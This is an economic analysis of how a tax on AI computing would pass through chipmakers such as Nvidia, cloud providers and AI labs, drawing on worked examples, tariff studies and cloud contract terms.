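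| | Competition at both stages | One company owns both stages | Separate chipmaker and AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final price | $20 to $28 | $60 to $64 | $80 to $82 |
| Units sold | 80 to 72 | 40 to 36 | 20 to 18 |
| Pass-through | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Fall in units sold | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Companies' loss | $0 | $304 | $228 |
| Customers' loss | $608 | $152 | $38 |
| Tax revenue | $576 | $288 | $144 |

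Pass-through varies by a factor of four, but sales fall by 10% in every case. A small price rise can reduce sales as much as a large one because market power has already pushed the price to a level at which customers are very sensitive to increases. At $80, demand elasticity is 4, so a 2.5% price rise cuts sales by 10%, while at $20, elasticity is only 0.25, so the same fall in sales requires a 40% rise. A tax with low pass-through can therefore still reduce the amount of computing.

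In absolute terms, the tax reduces sales by eight units under competition and by only two in the chain with a separate chipmaker and AI company. But the two companies' markups had already kept sales in that chain to a quarter of the competitive level before the tax.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The 25% figure depends heavily on the assumption of a straight demand curve. Suppose instead that demand has a constant elasticity of 2. The chipmaker then charges twice its cost, and the AI company charges twice the chip price, so a chip that costs $20 to make sells for $40 and the final service sells for $80. An $8 tax raises the chipmaker's cost to $28, the chip price to $56 and the final price to $112. The final price rises by $32, so pass-through is 400%, compared with 100% under competition. Sales fall by about 49% in both cases.

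Equal falls in sales occur only with certain convenient demand curves. Suppose 20 customers would each pay up to $80 for one unit and another 20 would pay only $25. Under competition, the tax raises the price from $20 to $28, so the second group stops buying and sales halve. A monopolist would charge $80 and serve only the first group with or without the tax, so pass-through is zero and sales don't change. Market power can reduce a tax's effect on sales when high prices have already excluded the customers the tax would have driven away.

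The example also assumes that the chipmaker can produce as many chips as it wants for $20 each. If it could make only 15, it would sell them all for $70 each, and the final price would be $85. The $8 tax would then change neither price, because even with the tax the chipmaker would want to sell 18 chips if it could make them. It would still sell all 15 and bear the full $120 of tax itself. Only a tax above $20 a chip would lead it to produce less. The next section considers whether real chip supply is this tight.

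Pass-through also depends on the contract between the chipmaker and the AI company. Because each company adds its own markup, together they earn $1,200 before the tax, while a single owner would earn $1,600. They could share the extra $400 if the chipmaker sold chips at cost and charged the AI company a fixed annual fee. The AI company would then set the same price as a single owner, and pass-through to customers would double to 50%. A large buyer might also bargain over the chip price.

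Finally, the AI company in the example cannot economise on chips. A real lab could write more efficient software or look for untaxed hardware, so its purchases of taxed chips would fall further than its sales to customers.

### Wine: a tax followed through a real supply chain

Trade economists have tracked a tax through each step of a supply chain. In *Who Pays for Tariffs Along the Supply Chain?*, Flaaen, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2025) studied a 25% tariff that the United States imposed in October 2019 on certain European wines with no more than 14% alcohol. They matched confidential prices from a large American importer to shop prices for the same wines, and compared them with stronger and sparkling wines that were exempt.

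Foreign producers cut their prices by 5.2%. The importer raised its prices to distributors by 5.4%, and shop prices rose by 6.9%. The shop increase was much smaller than the 25% tariff rate because the tariff applied to the price at the border, which is a small part of what a shopper pays. On a bottle that had cost $5 at the border, the tariff came to $1.19 and the shop price rose by $1.59, which is pass-through of about 134% in dollars. The estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be as low as 68%.

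The importer's margin per bottle shrank, much as margins did in the straight-line example, while distributors and shops together earned more per bottle, which is closer to the constant-elasticity case. Flaaen and colleagues suggest that the importer accepted a smaller margin because shops could stock an untaxed wine instead. The tariff covered only about 10% of the wine Americans drink.

A tax on one type of AI chip might leave buyers with similar alternatives, but a tax on all AI computing would leave far fewer. American law also keeps wine importers, distributors and retailers separate, whereas Google operates at several stages of the AI supply chain. The wine study is good evidence that a tax can grow as it passes through a chain of markups, but we can't take a pass-through figure for compute from it.

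### The short run and the long run

Prices take time to adjust even when nothing physical has to change. The wine importer took about three months to change its prices, and shop prices took nearly a year to respond fully.

Supply changes even more slowly. Once a provider has built a data centre, it will usually keep the chips running as long as their income covers electricity and other running costs. Investors in a new data centre also need to recover the cost of construction and chips. A tax can therefore stop a new data centre from going ahead even if it closes no existing ones, and the resulting scarcity would gradually push up prices.

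Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that compute is sold in a competitive market and a tax equal to 10% of the price is introduced. In the first months, the supply elasticity is 0.1 and the demand elasticity is 0.5, so providers pass on about 17% of the tax and the quantity of compute falls by less than 1%. Some years later, after investors have changed their plans and customers have found substitutes, the elasticities might be 4 and 1. Pass-through would then be 80%, and quantity would be 8% lower than without the tax. Pass-through rises in this example because the supply elasticity grows proportionally more than the demand elasticity. If the demand elasticity grew proportionally more, pass-through would fall, but the drop in quantity would still get larger.

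In the long run, a company with market power must also cover costs beyond those of making each unit, such as research. The chipmaker in the example earned $800 before the tax and $648 after it, counting only the $20 cost of making each chip. If designing the next generation required $700 of research, the chipmaker's profit would cover it only without the tax. The tax would at first reduce its sales by two chips, and later it could prevent the next generation from being developed.

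## How much would chipmakers absorb?

Real chip supply is about as tight as in the example where the chipmaker could make only 15 chips. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, finance chief Colette Kress said customers' forecasts pointed to growth of 100% in fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027. She expected revenue to grow by only about 70% because Nvidia could not get enough supply. By November, the company had raised its forecast to about 75% (Kerravala, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, 2026).

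In the simplest theory, a seller with fixed output absorbs a tax, paying it out of profit. The theory assumes that the seller already charges the highest price at which it can sell everything it makes. Nvidia may well charge less, in which case a modest chip tax would probably cut its profit for a few months and then raise the prices its customers pay.

### The market in late 2026

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 25, 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8%. About $25 of every $100 customers paid went on production and $8 on research, sales and administration, leaving $67 of operating profit.

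Nvidia's share of all spending on AI chips is hard to determine. Most chip companies don't disclose their sales, so Epoch AI estimates them, and the chips Google makes for its own data centres have no sale price. Nvidia's accounts allow a partial comparison. Its sales to hyperscalers, the biggest cloud and internet companies, were about $152 billion over the nine months to late October, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia's CFO, Colette Kress, expected the five largest hyperscalers to make nearly $800 billion in capital investments in 2026. That sum also covers land, buildings and power equipment, so Nvidia's share of the chip budget must be a good deal larger than the ratio of these two figures.

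Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and its chief executive until November, said on the August call that a new data centre costs about $60 billion per gigawatt of power capacity. Nvidia can now supply up to $40 billion of that, he said, in chips, networking and other equipment. On those figures, a 10% rise in Nvidia's prices would add almost 7% to the cost of a data centre whose owner bought everything it could from the company.

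Google is the largest alternative to Nvidia. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of TPUs, the chips it designs itself. Amazon has its own Trainium chips. AMD sells processors that compete directly with Nvidia's, and Epoch AI (2026) attributes most of those sales to Meta and Microsoft. According to the same methodology note, written in April, the chip company Broadcom planned to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.

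These rivals can't easily fill the gap that Nvidia leaves, because advanced AI chips tend to need the same scarce factory capacity, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. When an analyst asked Huang in August which shortage was worst, he wouldn't pick one and said the entire supply chain was "running flat out". Kress did single out memory, where prices had risen more than Nvidia expected. The company expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of its fiscal 2028, in January 2028.

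### Reasons to expect absorption

Nvidia could afford to absorb a tax of 25% of revenue. If it left its prices unchanged, it would still have about $42 of operating profit on every $100 of sales. But it might earn more by passing some of the tax on, as the monopolist in the earlier examples did.

Wide margins matter more when the tax is a percentage of the price, because a monopolist has a reason to charge more only for the part of the tax that falls on cost. At a 75% margin, cost is a quarter of the price, so a 10% tax would raise Nvidia's price only about as much as a per-unit tax worth 2.5% of the price. With linear demand and a constant unit cost, the increase would be about 1.25%.

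Nvidia's supply commitments also suggest that it would absorb some of the tax in the short run. By late October, it had promised its suppliers $390 billion for future components and capacity, up from $279 billion in July and $119 billion in April. Once Nvidia owes the money for a batch of memory, it gains little by leaving it unused, so it would rather sell the finished chip for somewhat less than not sell it.

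Some buyers also have bargaining power. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google and Amazon can respond to a price rise by making more of their own chips. Some labs can eventually do the same. OpenAI, for example, has announced its own chip, Jalapeño.

This threat is weaker if the government taxes all AI chips alike, because the alternatives also become more expensive. It is stronger if the tax applies only to chip sales, since a company that designs its own chips could avoid it. But even Amazon, which has had its own chips for years, agreed in August to install another 2 million Nvidia processors by mid-2028.

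Smaller buyers have fewer options than the hyperscalers. They include smaller cloud companies, businesses and government-backed projects, and they accounted for about 44% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the October quarter. Sales to this group had nearly tripled in a year. Huang says most of these customers lack the skills to assemble a system from different suppliers' parts and don't want to. If Nvidia absorbed part of a tax, it might offer discounts to Amazon or Microsoft while a regional cloud provider paid the full increase.

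### What a queue changes

Suppose a chipmaker can produce 850 chips a month and sells them for $100 each. Buyers want 1,000 at that price, and 10 fewer for every $1 increase. The chipmaker could charge $115 and still sell all 850, but it doesn't, so buyers have to wait.

The government now imposes a tax of $10 a chip, and the chipmaker raises its price to $110. Buyers still want 900 chips, more than it can make, so it sells 850 as before and keeps $100 on each. Buyers bear the whole tax. If the tax were $25 instead, the chipmaker could raise the price only to $115 without losing sales, so it would pass on $15 and absorb $10.

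| Tax per chip | Price | Buyers' part | Chipmaker's part | Chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | – | – | 850 |
| $10 | $110 | $10 | $0 | 850 |
| $25 | $115 | $15 | $10 | 850 |

In the earlier cases of fixed supply, pass-through was zero because the price was already the most that buyers would pay. Here chips sell for less than that, so pass-through can be 100%. The number of chips stays the same in both cases. The tax falls first on buyers, and cuts the chipmaker's profit only once the price including tax reaches the most they would pay.

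Nvidia's forecasts have the same proportions as this example. Demand growth of 100% and supply growth of 70% mean customers wanted about 18% more than the company expected to deliver. How far Nvidia could raise prices before that excess disappeared depends on the elasticity of demand, which the example assumes is 1 at the starting price. The 18% may also be too high, because Nvidia has an interest in telling investors that demand is strong, and customers who fear a shortage sometimes order more than they need.

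A seller might hold its price down for several reasons, and they lead to different predictions. If Nvidia's contracts fix prices for some months, the tax will reach customers when the contracts are renewed. If Nvidia is afraid of pushing customers towards Google's or Amazon's chips, a tax that also covers those chips makes a price increase safer. If it wants to avoid a reputation for exploiting a shortage, it can justify an increase by pointing to the tax, which customers can check. But if it has chosen a particular price to protect long-term relationships, it might keep that price and absorb the tax.

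How much chipmakers absorb also depends on where the tax applies. Even if the world supply of chips is fixed, the supply to the United States is not. If the United States taxed chips installed in American data centres and other countries didn't, Nvidia would have little reason to accept $90 from a buyer in Virginia when another in Japan or Germany would pay $100. It could send more chips abroad until American buyers matched the foreign price and paid the tax on top. Nvidia has plenty of foreign customers, and its revenue from government-backed AI projects around the world more than tripled in the year to July. If many countries adopted the tax together, Nvidia would have fewer untaxed buyers and would probably absorb more of the tax.

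### A rehearsal: the price of memory

A steep rise in memory prices in 2026 raised Nvidia's cost per chip, much as a per-unit tax would. The company's forecasts show how it planned to respond.

In August, Kress expected Nvidia's gross margin to fall from 75% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending in January 2027. She expected it to settle at 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028, as price increases took effect in the first quarter of that year. The company kept its forecast of 71% to 72% in November, secwatch.observer reports. By then, customers had learned of price increases of more than 15% on some AI servers. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* links these increases to memory costs.

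A margin that stays below its old level doesn't necessarily mean that the chipmaker absorbed part of the cost increase. The table uses the midpoint of each forecast range and a starting price of $100, with costs held constant after the first increase.

| | Before | Costs rise | Price increase takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $100.00 | $100.00 | $103.60 |
| Production cost | $25.00 | $28.50 | $28.50 |
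| Gross profit | $75.00 | $71.50 | $75.10 |
| Gross margin | 75% | 71.5% | 72.5% |

The margin recovers less than a third of its decline, but gross profit returns to its original level. Pass-through in dollars is about 104%. A company that passes on a cost increase dollar for dollar reports a lower percentage margin because it earns the same profit on a larger sale.

The estimate is rough. If the margin settled at 72%, the bottom of the range, pass-through would be about 50%, and at 73% it would be about 160%. Nvidia also expected memory prices to keep rising. If they did, it would need larger price increases to reach the same margin, and pass-through would be higher. The margin also depends on which products Nvidia sells, particularly in a quarter when its new Vera Rubin systems make up a growing share of sales.

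Demand was also rising at the same time as memory prices. Kress described the memory shortage as a symptom of the demand that was driving Nvidia's own growth, so the company might have raised its prices even if its costs had stayed the same. A tax would raise costs without raising demand. Nvidia's competitors also faced higher memory prices, so the increase is a better guide to a tax on all AI chips than to a tax on one company's chips.

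Still, the episode is evidence against the idea that Nvidia must absorb any added cost when its supply is limited. If it had already been charging the most that buyers would pay, higher costs alone would not have allowed it to raise prices. Nvidia expected lower margins for roughly two quarters before higher prices took effect, and a tax introduced with little notice might well have the same effect.

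### Nvidia's suppliers

Nvidia could try to recover some of a tax by paying its suppliers less. Its cost of revenue was about $29 billion in the October quarter, and much of that went to TSMC, memory makers and the companies that assemble its systems.

Memory makers are in a strong position to refuse to absorb part of the tax. Nvidia names three major suppliers. All three have more orders than they can fill, and they have just raised prices for their biggest customer. They can also sell memory for other uses. Nvidia's sales for consumer PCs slowed in the July quarter, partly because memory had become expensive, which suggests that AI and ordinary computers compete for some of the same production capacity.

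If a tax made Nvidia unwilling to pay as much for memory, memory makers could sell more to PC and phone companies instead. Memory prices would fall a little, so they would bear some of the tax. PC buyers would benefit, and the world would produce fewer AI chips. The switch would take time because high-bandwidth memory for AI chips is a specialised product.

Packaging capacity has fewer other uses. The owner of a factory that can do little except join memory to AI dies has to accept a lower price or leave it idle, so in theory buyers can push its prices down more easily. But TSMC makes the dies as well as packaging them, and Nvidia has little bargaining power over it while supply is short.

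Nvidia's commitments also limit how much of a tax it can pass back to suppliers in the near term. In July, it had promised suppliers $279 billion, of which $267 billion was due by January 2029. If those agreements set prices as well as quantities, suppliers are protected from a new tax until the agreements expire. If the agreements leave prices open, suppliers could gain or lose, and the current shortage would favour them.

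When Nvidia absorbs a dollar of tax, most of it probably comes out of Nvidia's own profit for the first few years. Its suppliers start to bear some of the tax later, when Nvidia places new orders.

### What happened to the levies on chips for China

The closest thing to a test is the US government's claim on chips sold to China, first 15% of revenue and later 25%. Both levies applied to Nvidia, which has very wide margins, but it sold almost nothing under either, so they provide little evidence of how much a chipmaker would absorb.

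Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market. H20 sales were "insignificant" in the quarter to October 2025, which began shortly before the 15% agreement, as Kress says in Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. Nvidia told investors in its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the large orders it had hoped for never came.

The more powerful H200 did reach Chinese customers, but in small numbers. These shipments made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, or under $890 million. A 25% levy on these sales would raise at most about $220 million, or about 0.2% of the company's revenue for the quarter. Nvidia's forecasts since then have assumed no sales of data-centre processors to China.

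Nvidia attributes its caution to geopolitical uncertainty, and its sales depend on American licences and on whether Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy. A refusal by either government would limit sales far more than a 25% charge, so these low volumes should not be blamed on the levy.

There is one clue about margins. Kress said in August that the current shipments to China were lowering the company's overall gross margin. That sounds like evidence that Nvidia was absorbing the levy, but the arithmetic from the memory episode applies here too. Take a chip that costs $25 to make and sells for $100, and suppose Nvidia records the levy as a cost:

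| | No levy | 25% levy, same price | 25% levy, fully passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 | $100 | $133.33 |
| Levy | $0 | $25 | $33.33 |
| Gross profit | $75 | $50 | $75 |
| Gross margin | 75% | 50% | 56% |

Full absorption and full pass-through would both have lowered the margin. The H200 is also an older product, which might earn less than Nvidia's newest systems even without a levy. To distinguish absorption from pass-through, an outsider would need to know what Chinese customers paid for each chip and what comparable buyers paid elsewhere.

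The agreements do show how much Nvidia was prepared to give up to sell in China. It accepted 15% and later 25% because it could not otherwise sell such chips there, and a company in that position gains from any deal that leaves the price above its costs. But Nvidia can already sell everything it makes to American customers, so the agreements are weak evidence of how it would respond to a tax at home.

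The January 2026 tariff is no more informative about American prices, because it exempts the purchases that matter most for training. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.9%, 75.0% and 74.8% in the quarters to April, July and October, but the tariff could hardly have changed those figures, since most of Nvidia's American customers didn't have to pay it.

### Who paid other American tariffs

Studies of wider tariffs have far more transactions to draw on. *The Impact of the 2018 Tariffs on Prices and Welfare* (Amiti, Redding and Weinstein, 2019) uses monthly customs records to compare imports that became subject to new US tariffs in 2018 with imports that did not. Foreign sellers barely cut their pre-duty prices to offset the tariffs, so American importers bore almost the whole cost at the border.

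The same economists revisited the question with another year of data in *Who's Paying for the US Tariffs?* (2020). The general result held except in steel, where foreign producers had cut their prices enough to bear roughly half of the tariff.

In *Tracking the Short-Run Price Impact of U.S. Tariffs*, Cavallo, Llamas and Vazquez (2025) used retail prices rather than prices at the border. They matched daily prices at large American retailers to each product's country of origin and tariff rate. Prices of imported goods rose about twice as much as those of domestic goods, and by autumn 2025 retail prices had risen by roughly a fifth to a quarter of the tariff rate.

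That lower figure doesn't mean foreign sellers absorbed the rest. As with wine, the tariff applies to the price at the border, which is only part of the shop price. Retailers and importers can also accept thinner margins for a while, or sell stock imported before the tariff.

None of these results applies directly to Nvidia. An ordinary exporter may earn a few per cent on each sale and couldn't absorb a 25% tariff for long, but Nvidia could. The customs studies therefore probably understate how much a supplier with large margins might absorb. But most exporters have competitors in countries or industries that the tariff doesn't cover, which gives them a reason to hold their prices down. Nvidia would have less reason to do so under a tax on all AI chips, because the tax would also cover its rivals' chips.

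Steel may be the most useful comparison. Steel mills and chip factories are both expensive to build and costly to leave idle, so their owners have reason to accept lower prices to keep them running. But foreign steelmakers cut their prices when they needed to keep American customers, whereas in late 2026 AI customers are competing for chips. The steel result is therefore a better guide to what chipmakers might do after the shortage ends than to what they might do now.

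### Why an absorbed tax can still mean fewer chips

If this reasoning is wrong and Nvidia absorbs a chip tax in full, buyers would pay the same price and, for a while, receive the same number of chips. But the tax may still reduce how many chips the industry makes a few years later.

Nvidia owns no large chip factories, and it spent only $2.7 billion on property, equipment and intangible assets in the July quarter, against revenue of $96.2 billion. Its suppliers build the production capacity, and they are more willing to build when Nvidia has promised to buy the output. The key decision is therefore how much Nvidia commits to buying several years ahead.

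A reasonable tax could affect how many parts Nvidia orders for future chips, despite its 75% margin. That margin is on chips it has already sold in a boom, but it has to commit to buying parts for 2030 without knowing what demand will be. In a made-up example, Nvidia has to commit $40 for the parts of one extra chip, more than today's $25 because suppliers need a new factory. It thinks there is a 40% chance that the boom continues and the chip sells for $100, and a 60% chance of a slump in which it sells for $20. Its expected revenue is $52, so the order is worth placing. If it expects to absorb a 25% tax on revenue, its expected revenue after tax is $39, and it doesn't place the order.

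The next order from an existing factory might still be well worth placing under the same tax, so the effect would depend on how many possible orders are only just worth placing. Nobody outside Nvidia knows that number, but it may be small while customers want more than the company can deliver. It would grow if the shortage eased or investors became less confident in AI.

The delay could be long, because a tax introduced in 2027 would come after Nvidia had committed to most of its supplies for the next two years. Kerravala reports that some of its agreements now run to the end of the decade. Nvidia could most easily cut orders it hasn't yet placed. If it did, chips would become scarcer than they would otherwise be, and prices would rise. Buyers would then bear part of a tax that had at first seemed to fall on the chipmaker alone.

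Nvidia's profits also help pay for its customers' data centres. It had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs by August, and it has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion in connection with a site in Ohio where OpenAI will lease capacity. Kress expected labs that rely on this kind of support to account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the following year. If its profits fell, Nvidia might offer less support, and a lab could find it harder to finance a large cluster even if chip prices hadn't changed.

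This effect would probably be small at low tax rates. In the October quarter, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, about 24% of its revenue. A 5% tax on revenue would have cost it $5.8 billion, which it could have covered by buying back fewer shares.

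## Would cloud providers pass the tax on to AI labs?

A cloud provider may pay more for chips because Nvidia has raised prices to cover a chip tax, or it may itself owe a tax on its electricity, its revenue or the chip time it rents out. Who pays at first depends on the provider's contracts with AI labs. The provider generally adds a sales tax on rented compute to the lab's bill, but it may have to bear a tax on its own costs or revenue until it can raise its prices.

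### What the contracts require

CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has disclosed its contracts with OpenAI and Meta. Under CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, OpenAI is responsible for duties and taxes "relating to" its purchase of services, including sales taxes and value-added taxes. If CoreWeave has to collect or pay such a tax, it adds the amount to OpenAI's invoice. With a new 3% sales tax on rented compute, OpenAI would therefore pay $103 for every $100 of chip time, and CoreWeave would still keep $100.

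CoreWeave and OpenAI could dispute whether OpenAI must cover a 3% tax on CoreWeave's revenue. If CoreWeave couldn't bill OpenAI for the tax, it would keep only $97 of every $100 it charged. CoreWeave could argue that it owes the tax because OpenAI bought something, so the tax clause in their contract applies. OpenAI could reply that the clause's examples are all taxes on sales, whereas this is a tax on the seller's business. The clause in CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta is very similar but excludes taxes on CoreWeave's net income. That exclusion helps CoreWeave's case against Meta, because the two companies could have excluded taxes on revenue as well and didn't.

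Senator Wyden's proposed revenue tax, as described by the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff, would sometimes tax an operator on a minimum figure calculated from its costs, even if its actual revenue was lower. CoreWeave would find this extra tax harder to add to a customer's bill, because it would have little to do with what the customer bought.

CoreWeave would probably bear a chip tariff or an electricity tax until its contract with OpenAI ended, because it buys the chips and the power and sells OpenAI only the finished service. When OpenAI asks for an extra feature, the contract lets CoreWeave charge the cost of that feature plus a margin, but the published text has no such formula for new taxes or more expensive equipment. The order forms, which set the actual prices and override the main agreement, might include one, but the companies keep them confidential.

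Customers without a negotiated contract have less protection. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), adds a tax to the bill if the law requires or authorises it to collect that tax from customers. It pays its own taxes, but it can raise its prices on 30 days' notice, so a small lab might be paying for a chip tariff within weeks. Google (2025) can change its cloud prices at any time unless it has agreed otherwise with the customer.

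| New tax | Who pays first under CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI | Who pays first under AWS's standard terms |
|---|---|---|
| Sales tax on rented compute | OpenAI | Customer |
| Tax on the provider's revenue | Open to dispute | Customer if the law lets AWS collect it, otherwise AWS |
| Chip tariff or electricity tax | Probably CoreWeave | AWS, until it raises prices |

Small differences in contract wording can determine whether the cloud provider or its customer bears the tax. Suppose a law told customers to withhold 3% of each payment and send it to the government, as Wyden's staff suggest for some data centres in space. On a $100 bill, an AWS customer would have to increase its total payment to about $103.09 so that AWS still received $100. Meta could send CoreWeave $97, and their contract would treat the bill as paid in full.

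A provider that can't pass on a revenue tax could lose much of its profit. *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100* (Michel, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers a data centre with $220 million of revenue and a 15% profit margin before tax. A 3% revenue tax would cost it $6.6 million, or a fifth of its $33 million profit. In Santa Clara County, California, such a data centre already pays an estimated 80% of its profit in tax, so the new tax would take the rest.

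Michel assumes that the data centre doesn't raise its prices, which is realistic for a provider tied to a fixed price but not for one that can renegotiate. A price increase of about 3.1% would restore the data centre's profit if customers kept renting as much as before.

Long contracts also delay any effect of the tax on how much computing labs do. CoreWeave earns most of its revenue from customers that have agreed to pay for capacity whether or not they use it. A lab with such a contract would owe a sales tax even on idle chips, so the tax would give it no reason to use fewer chips until the contract ended.

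### When the contract comes up for renewal

When a contract comes up for renewal, the provider can ask for a price that covers the tax. If all its competitors owe the same tax, none can undercut it by offering untaxed compute. As with Nvidia, how much the provider can add while capacity is short depends on whether it already charges the most its customers will pay.

In the long run, prices have to cover the tax on new data centres, so the discount that Wyden's staff would give data centres with older equipment goes to the provider and doesn't lower what labs pay. Suppose a new data centre owes 3% and is worth building only if its owner keeps $100 a block after tax. The market price eventually settles at about $103.09. A data centre with a fifth of its assets from before 2024 can charge the same price but owes only 2.4%, so it keeps $100.62.

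The largest labs negotiate their own prices. In March 2025, CoreWeave announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion, and by September two extensions had raised the maximum to $22.4 billion (CoreWeave, 2025). At the end of 2024, all of CoreWeave's customers together had committed to $15.1 billion of future payments. CoreWeave would struggle to replace OpenAI quickly, but OpenAI would also struggle to find that much capacity elsewhere.

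In such a negotiation, the tax changes the price mainly by changing what each side could get from someone else. Suppose the provider's next-best tenant would pay $90 a block and the lab's next-best option would cost $110. Any price in between suits them both, and they settle on $100. The government then charges the provider $10 for each block, whichever tenant rents it.

| What happens to the alternatives | Least the provider will accept | Most the lab will pay | Agreed price | Pass-through |
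|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $90 | $110 | $100 | – |
| Rents rise by $10 throughout the market | $100 | $120 | $110 | 100% |
| Rents rise by $10, but the lab can build its own untaxed data centre for $110 a block | $100 | $110 | $105 | 50% |
| Rents don't rise | $90 | $110 | $100 | 0% |

A lab's size is therefore not enough to protect it from the tax. If every other provider has raised its prices, the lab can't get an untaxed price by threatening to switch, but it might by threatening to build its own data centre. At a high enough tax rate, it would build one. With a $25 tax passed on throughout the market, the provider would want at least $115 a block, which is more than the lab's cost of building.

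OpenAI, a large customer, won concessions on other matters in its contract with CoreWeave. CoreWeave can't change the agreed technical specifications without OpenAI's written consent, while its contract with Meta allows it to modify or remove features after giving notice. Yet OpenAI's contract lacks the explicit exclusion for taxes on CoreWeave's net income that Meta's has. In May 2025, OpenAI may not have thought a special tax on compute was likely. Labs negotiating now, with several such taxes before Congress, have more reason to ask for protection.

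### Taxes on cloud services and on equipment

Chicago has taxed cloud services for about a decade, under a tax on leased property. The customer owes the tax, which applies to use in Chicago even if the property was leased elsewhere (Avalara, *Chicago’s Lease Transaction Tax broadened*, 2016). The city started with a reduced cloud rate of 5.25% in 2016. It raised the rate to 7.25% in 2020 and 9% in 2021 (Partridge, *Chicago “Cloud Tax” Increase*, 2020). The rate rose to 11% in January 2025 (City of Chicago, *Chicago Tax Rate Changes as of January 2025*, 2025) and to 15% a year later (EY, 2026).

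On a cloud bill of $100,000 before tax, a Chicago customer's total has gone from $105,250 to $115,000. The provider has passed on the full tax only if it would also have charged $100,000 without the tax. To find out, an economist would need to compare what similar customers paid in Chicago and in other cities.

Providers probably pass on almost all of Chicago's tax, because they can rent the same servers to untaxed customers in Milwaukee. A national tax would leave them with fewer such customers. Chicago's tax is also weak evidence about training the largest models, since a lab that works elsewhere doesn't use its rented chips in Chicago.

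Providers can also face a delayed bill. Avalara warned in 2016 that the city could hold cloud companies liable for up to four years of past tax. A company that hadn't collected the tax would have had to recover it from old customers or pay it out of profit.

Ramzanali lists taxes on computer equipment separately from taxes on cloud services, and the two would affect labs differently. Chicago's tax on cloud services depends on where the customer is, so every provider serving that customer faces it. A state sales tax on servers depends on where the servers are. A data centre in a state with the tax may compete for the same lab with data centres in states without it, so its owner can't simply add the tax to the rent. The owner is more likely to accept a lower profit on existing sites and build the next one in another state.

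Many states avoid this problem by exempting data centres. The Texas comptroller's office estimates that the state's exemption will cost at least $3.1 billion in sales tax over two years, according to Truthout's *Texas’s Tax Breaks for Data Centers May Be Largest for Any State* (2026). While the exemptions last, they leave little evidence of how providers would respond to the full tax.

Virginia Governor Abigail Spanberger argued that ending the state's tax exemption early would break a promise to the industry, Bloomberg Law reports. A provider that had signed fixed-price contracts relying on that promise would itself have had to pay the tax on replacement equipment.

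If every state taxed the equipment, providers couldn't avoid the tax by building elsewhere in the country, and labs would eventually bear much more of it. A 6% sales tax on the $40 billion of Nvidia equipment in a one-gigawatt data centre would add $2.4 billion, or about 4% of the total cost. The owner would need to recover this from its tenants over the life of the equipment.

### Rental prices during the rise in memory costs

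The rise in memory prices in 2025 and 2026 looks like a better test of a national tax, because it affected all providers at once. Buyers of some AI servers faced price increases of more than 15%. But demand for AI was also growing, so an increase in rental prices over this period isn't necessarily pass-through.

Suppose, for illustration, that a new data centre must charge $100 a block to break even: $50 for servers, $20 for the building and other investment, and $30 for electricity and staff. If servers become 15% more expensive, the break-even price rises to $107.50. If a provider then raised its price from $100 to $120, the higher server cost could explain at most $7.50 of the increase. The other $12.50 would most likely be due to customers competing for scarce capacity, and even the $7.50 might be due to demand.

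Older chips make it easier to separate the effect of memory costs from the effect of demand. A provider that installed a server in 2024 bought the memory at 2024 prices, so the later increase didn't make that server more expensive to run. If its rental price rose in 2026, the cause was probably demand, and the owner earned more profit on the same machine. Higher memory costs could have raised rents indirectly by discouraging providers from adding servers, but that is unlikely when customers already wanted more servers than Nvidia could supply.

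A tax on rentals would also reach labs sooner than higher memory prices do. Higher memory prices raise a provider's costs gradually, as it buys new equipment, whereas a rental tax would apply to all the chips it rents out from the first day. A customer with a fixed-price contract might not be affected by expensive memory for years, but a new sales tax would appear on its next invoice.

### Companies that train on their own chips

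A tax on cloud sales would not apply when Google, Meta and xAI train models on hardware they own. Meta also rents from CoreWeave and would pay the tax on those rentals. Suppose a training run takes 100 million chip-hours and chip time rents for $3 an hour. If the pre-tax price stayed the same under a 10% tax on rentals, a lab that rents would pay $30 million in tax, while a lab that owned its chips would pay no tax on an identical run.

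The tax could even lead the second lab to train more. In the earlier example, a $10 tax lowered what providers kept from $100 a block to $96. A company that rents out chips and also trains its own models would then give up only $96 by keeping a block for itself, so it would have a reason to keep more blocks. Rented compute would become scarcer, which would push more of the tax onto labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Google could end up using some of the compute they gave up for its own training runs.

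Faivre and Cen suggest taxing internal use at a fixed sum per unit, which would close this gap. At 30 cents a chip-hour, each lab in the example would owe $30 million. A percentage tax on internal use would have no market price to apply to. Google could record an internal price in its accounts, but it could then reduce its tax by recording a lower one. If it recorded $1 an hour instead of $3, a 10% tax would raise only a third as much.

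Under a fixed hourly charge, a lab with the fastest chips would pay the least tax per operation. A charge of 30 cents an hour is 10% of the price of a chip that rents for $3 an hour, but only 5% for a chip that works twice as fast and rents for $6. Faivre and Cen consider a percentage tax more natural for rented compute, because some compute is more valuable and the price reflects this. The government could also charge per operation, but it would then need to measure how much arithmetic the chips had done as well as how long they had run.

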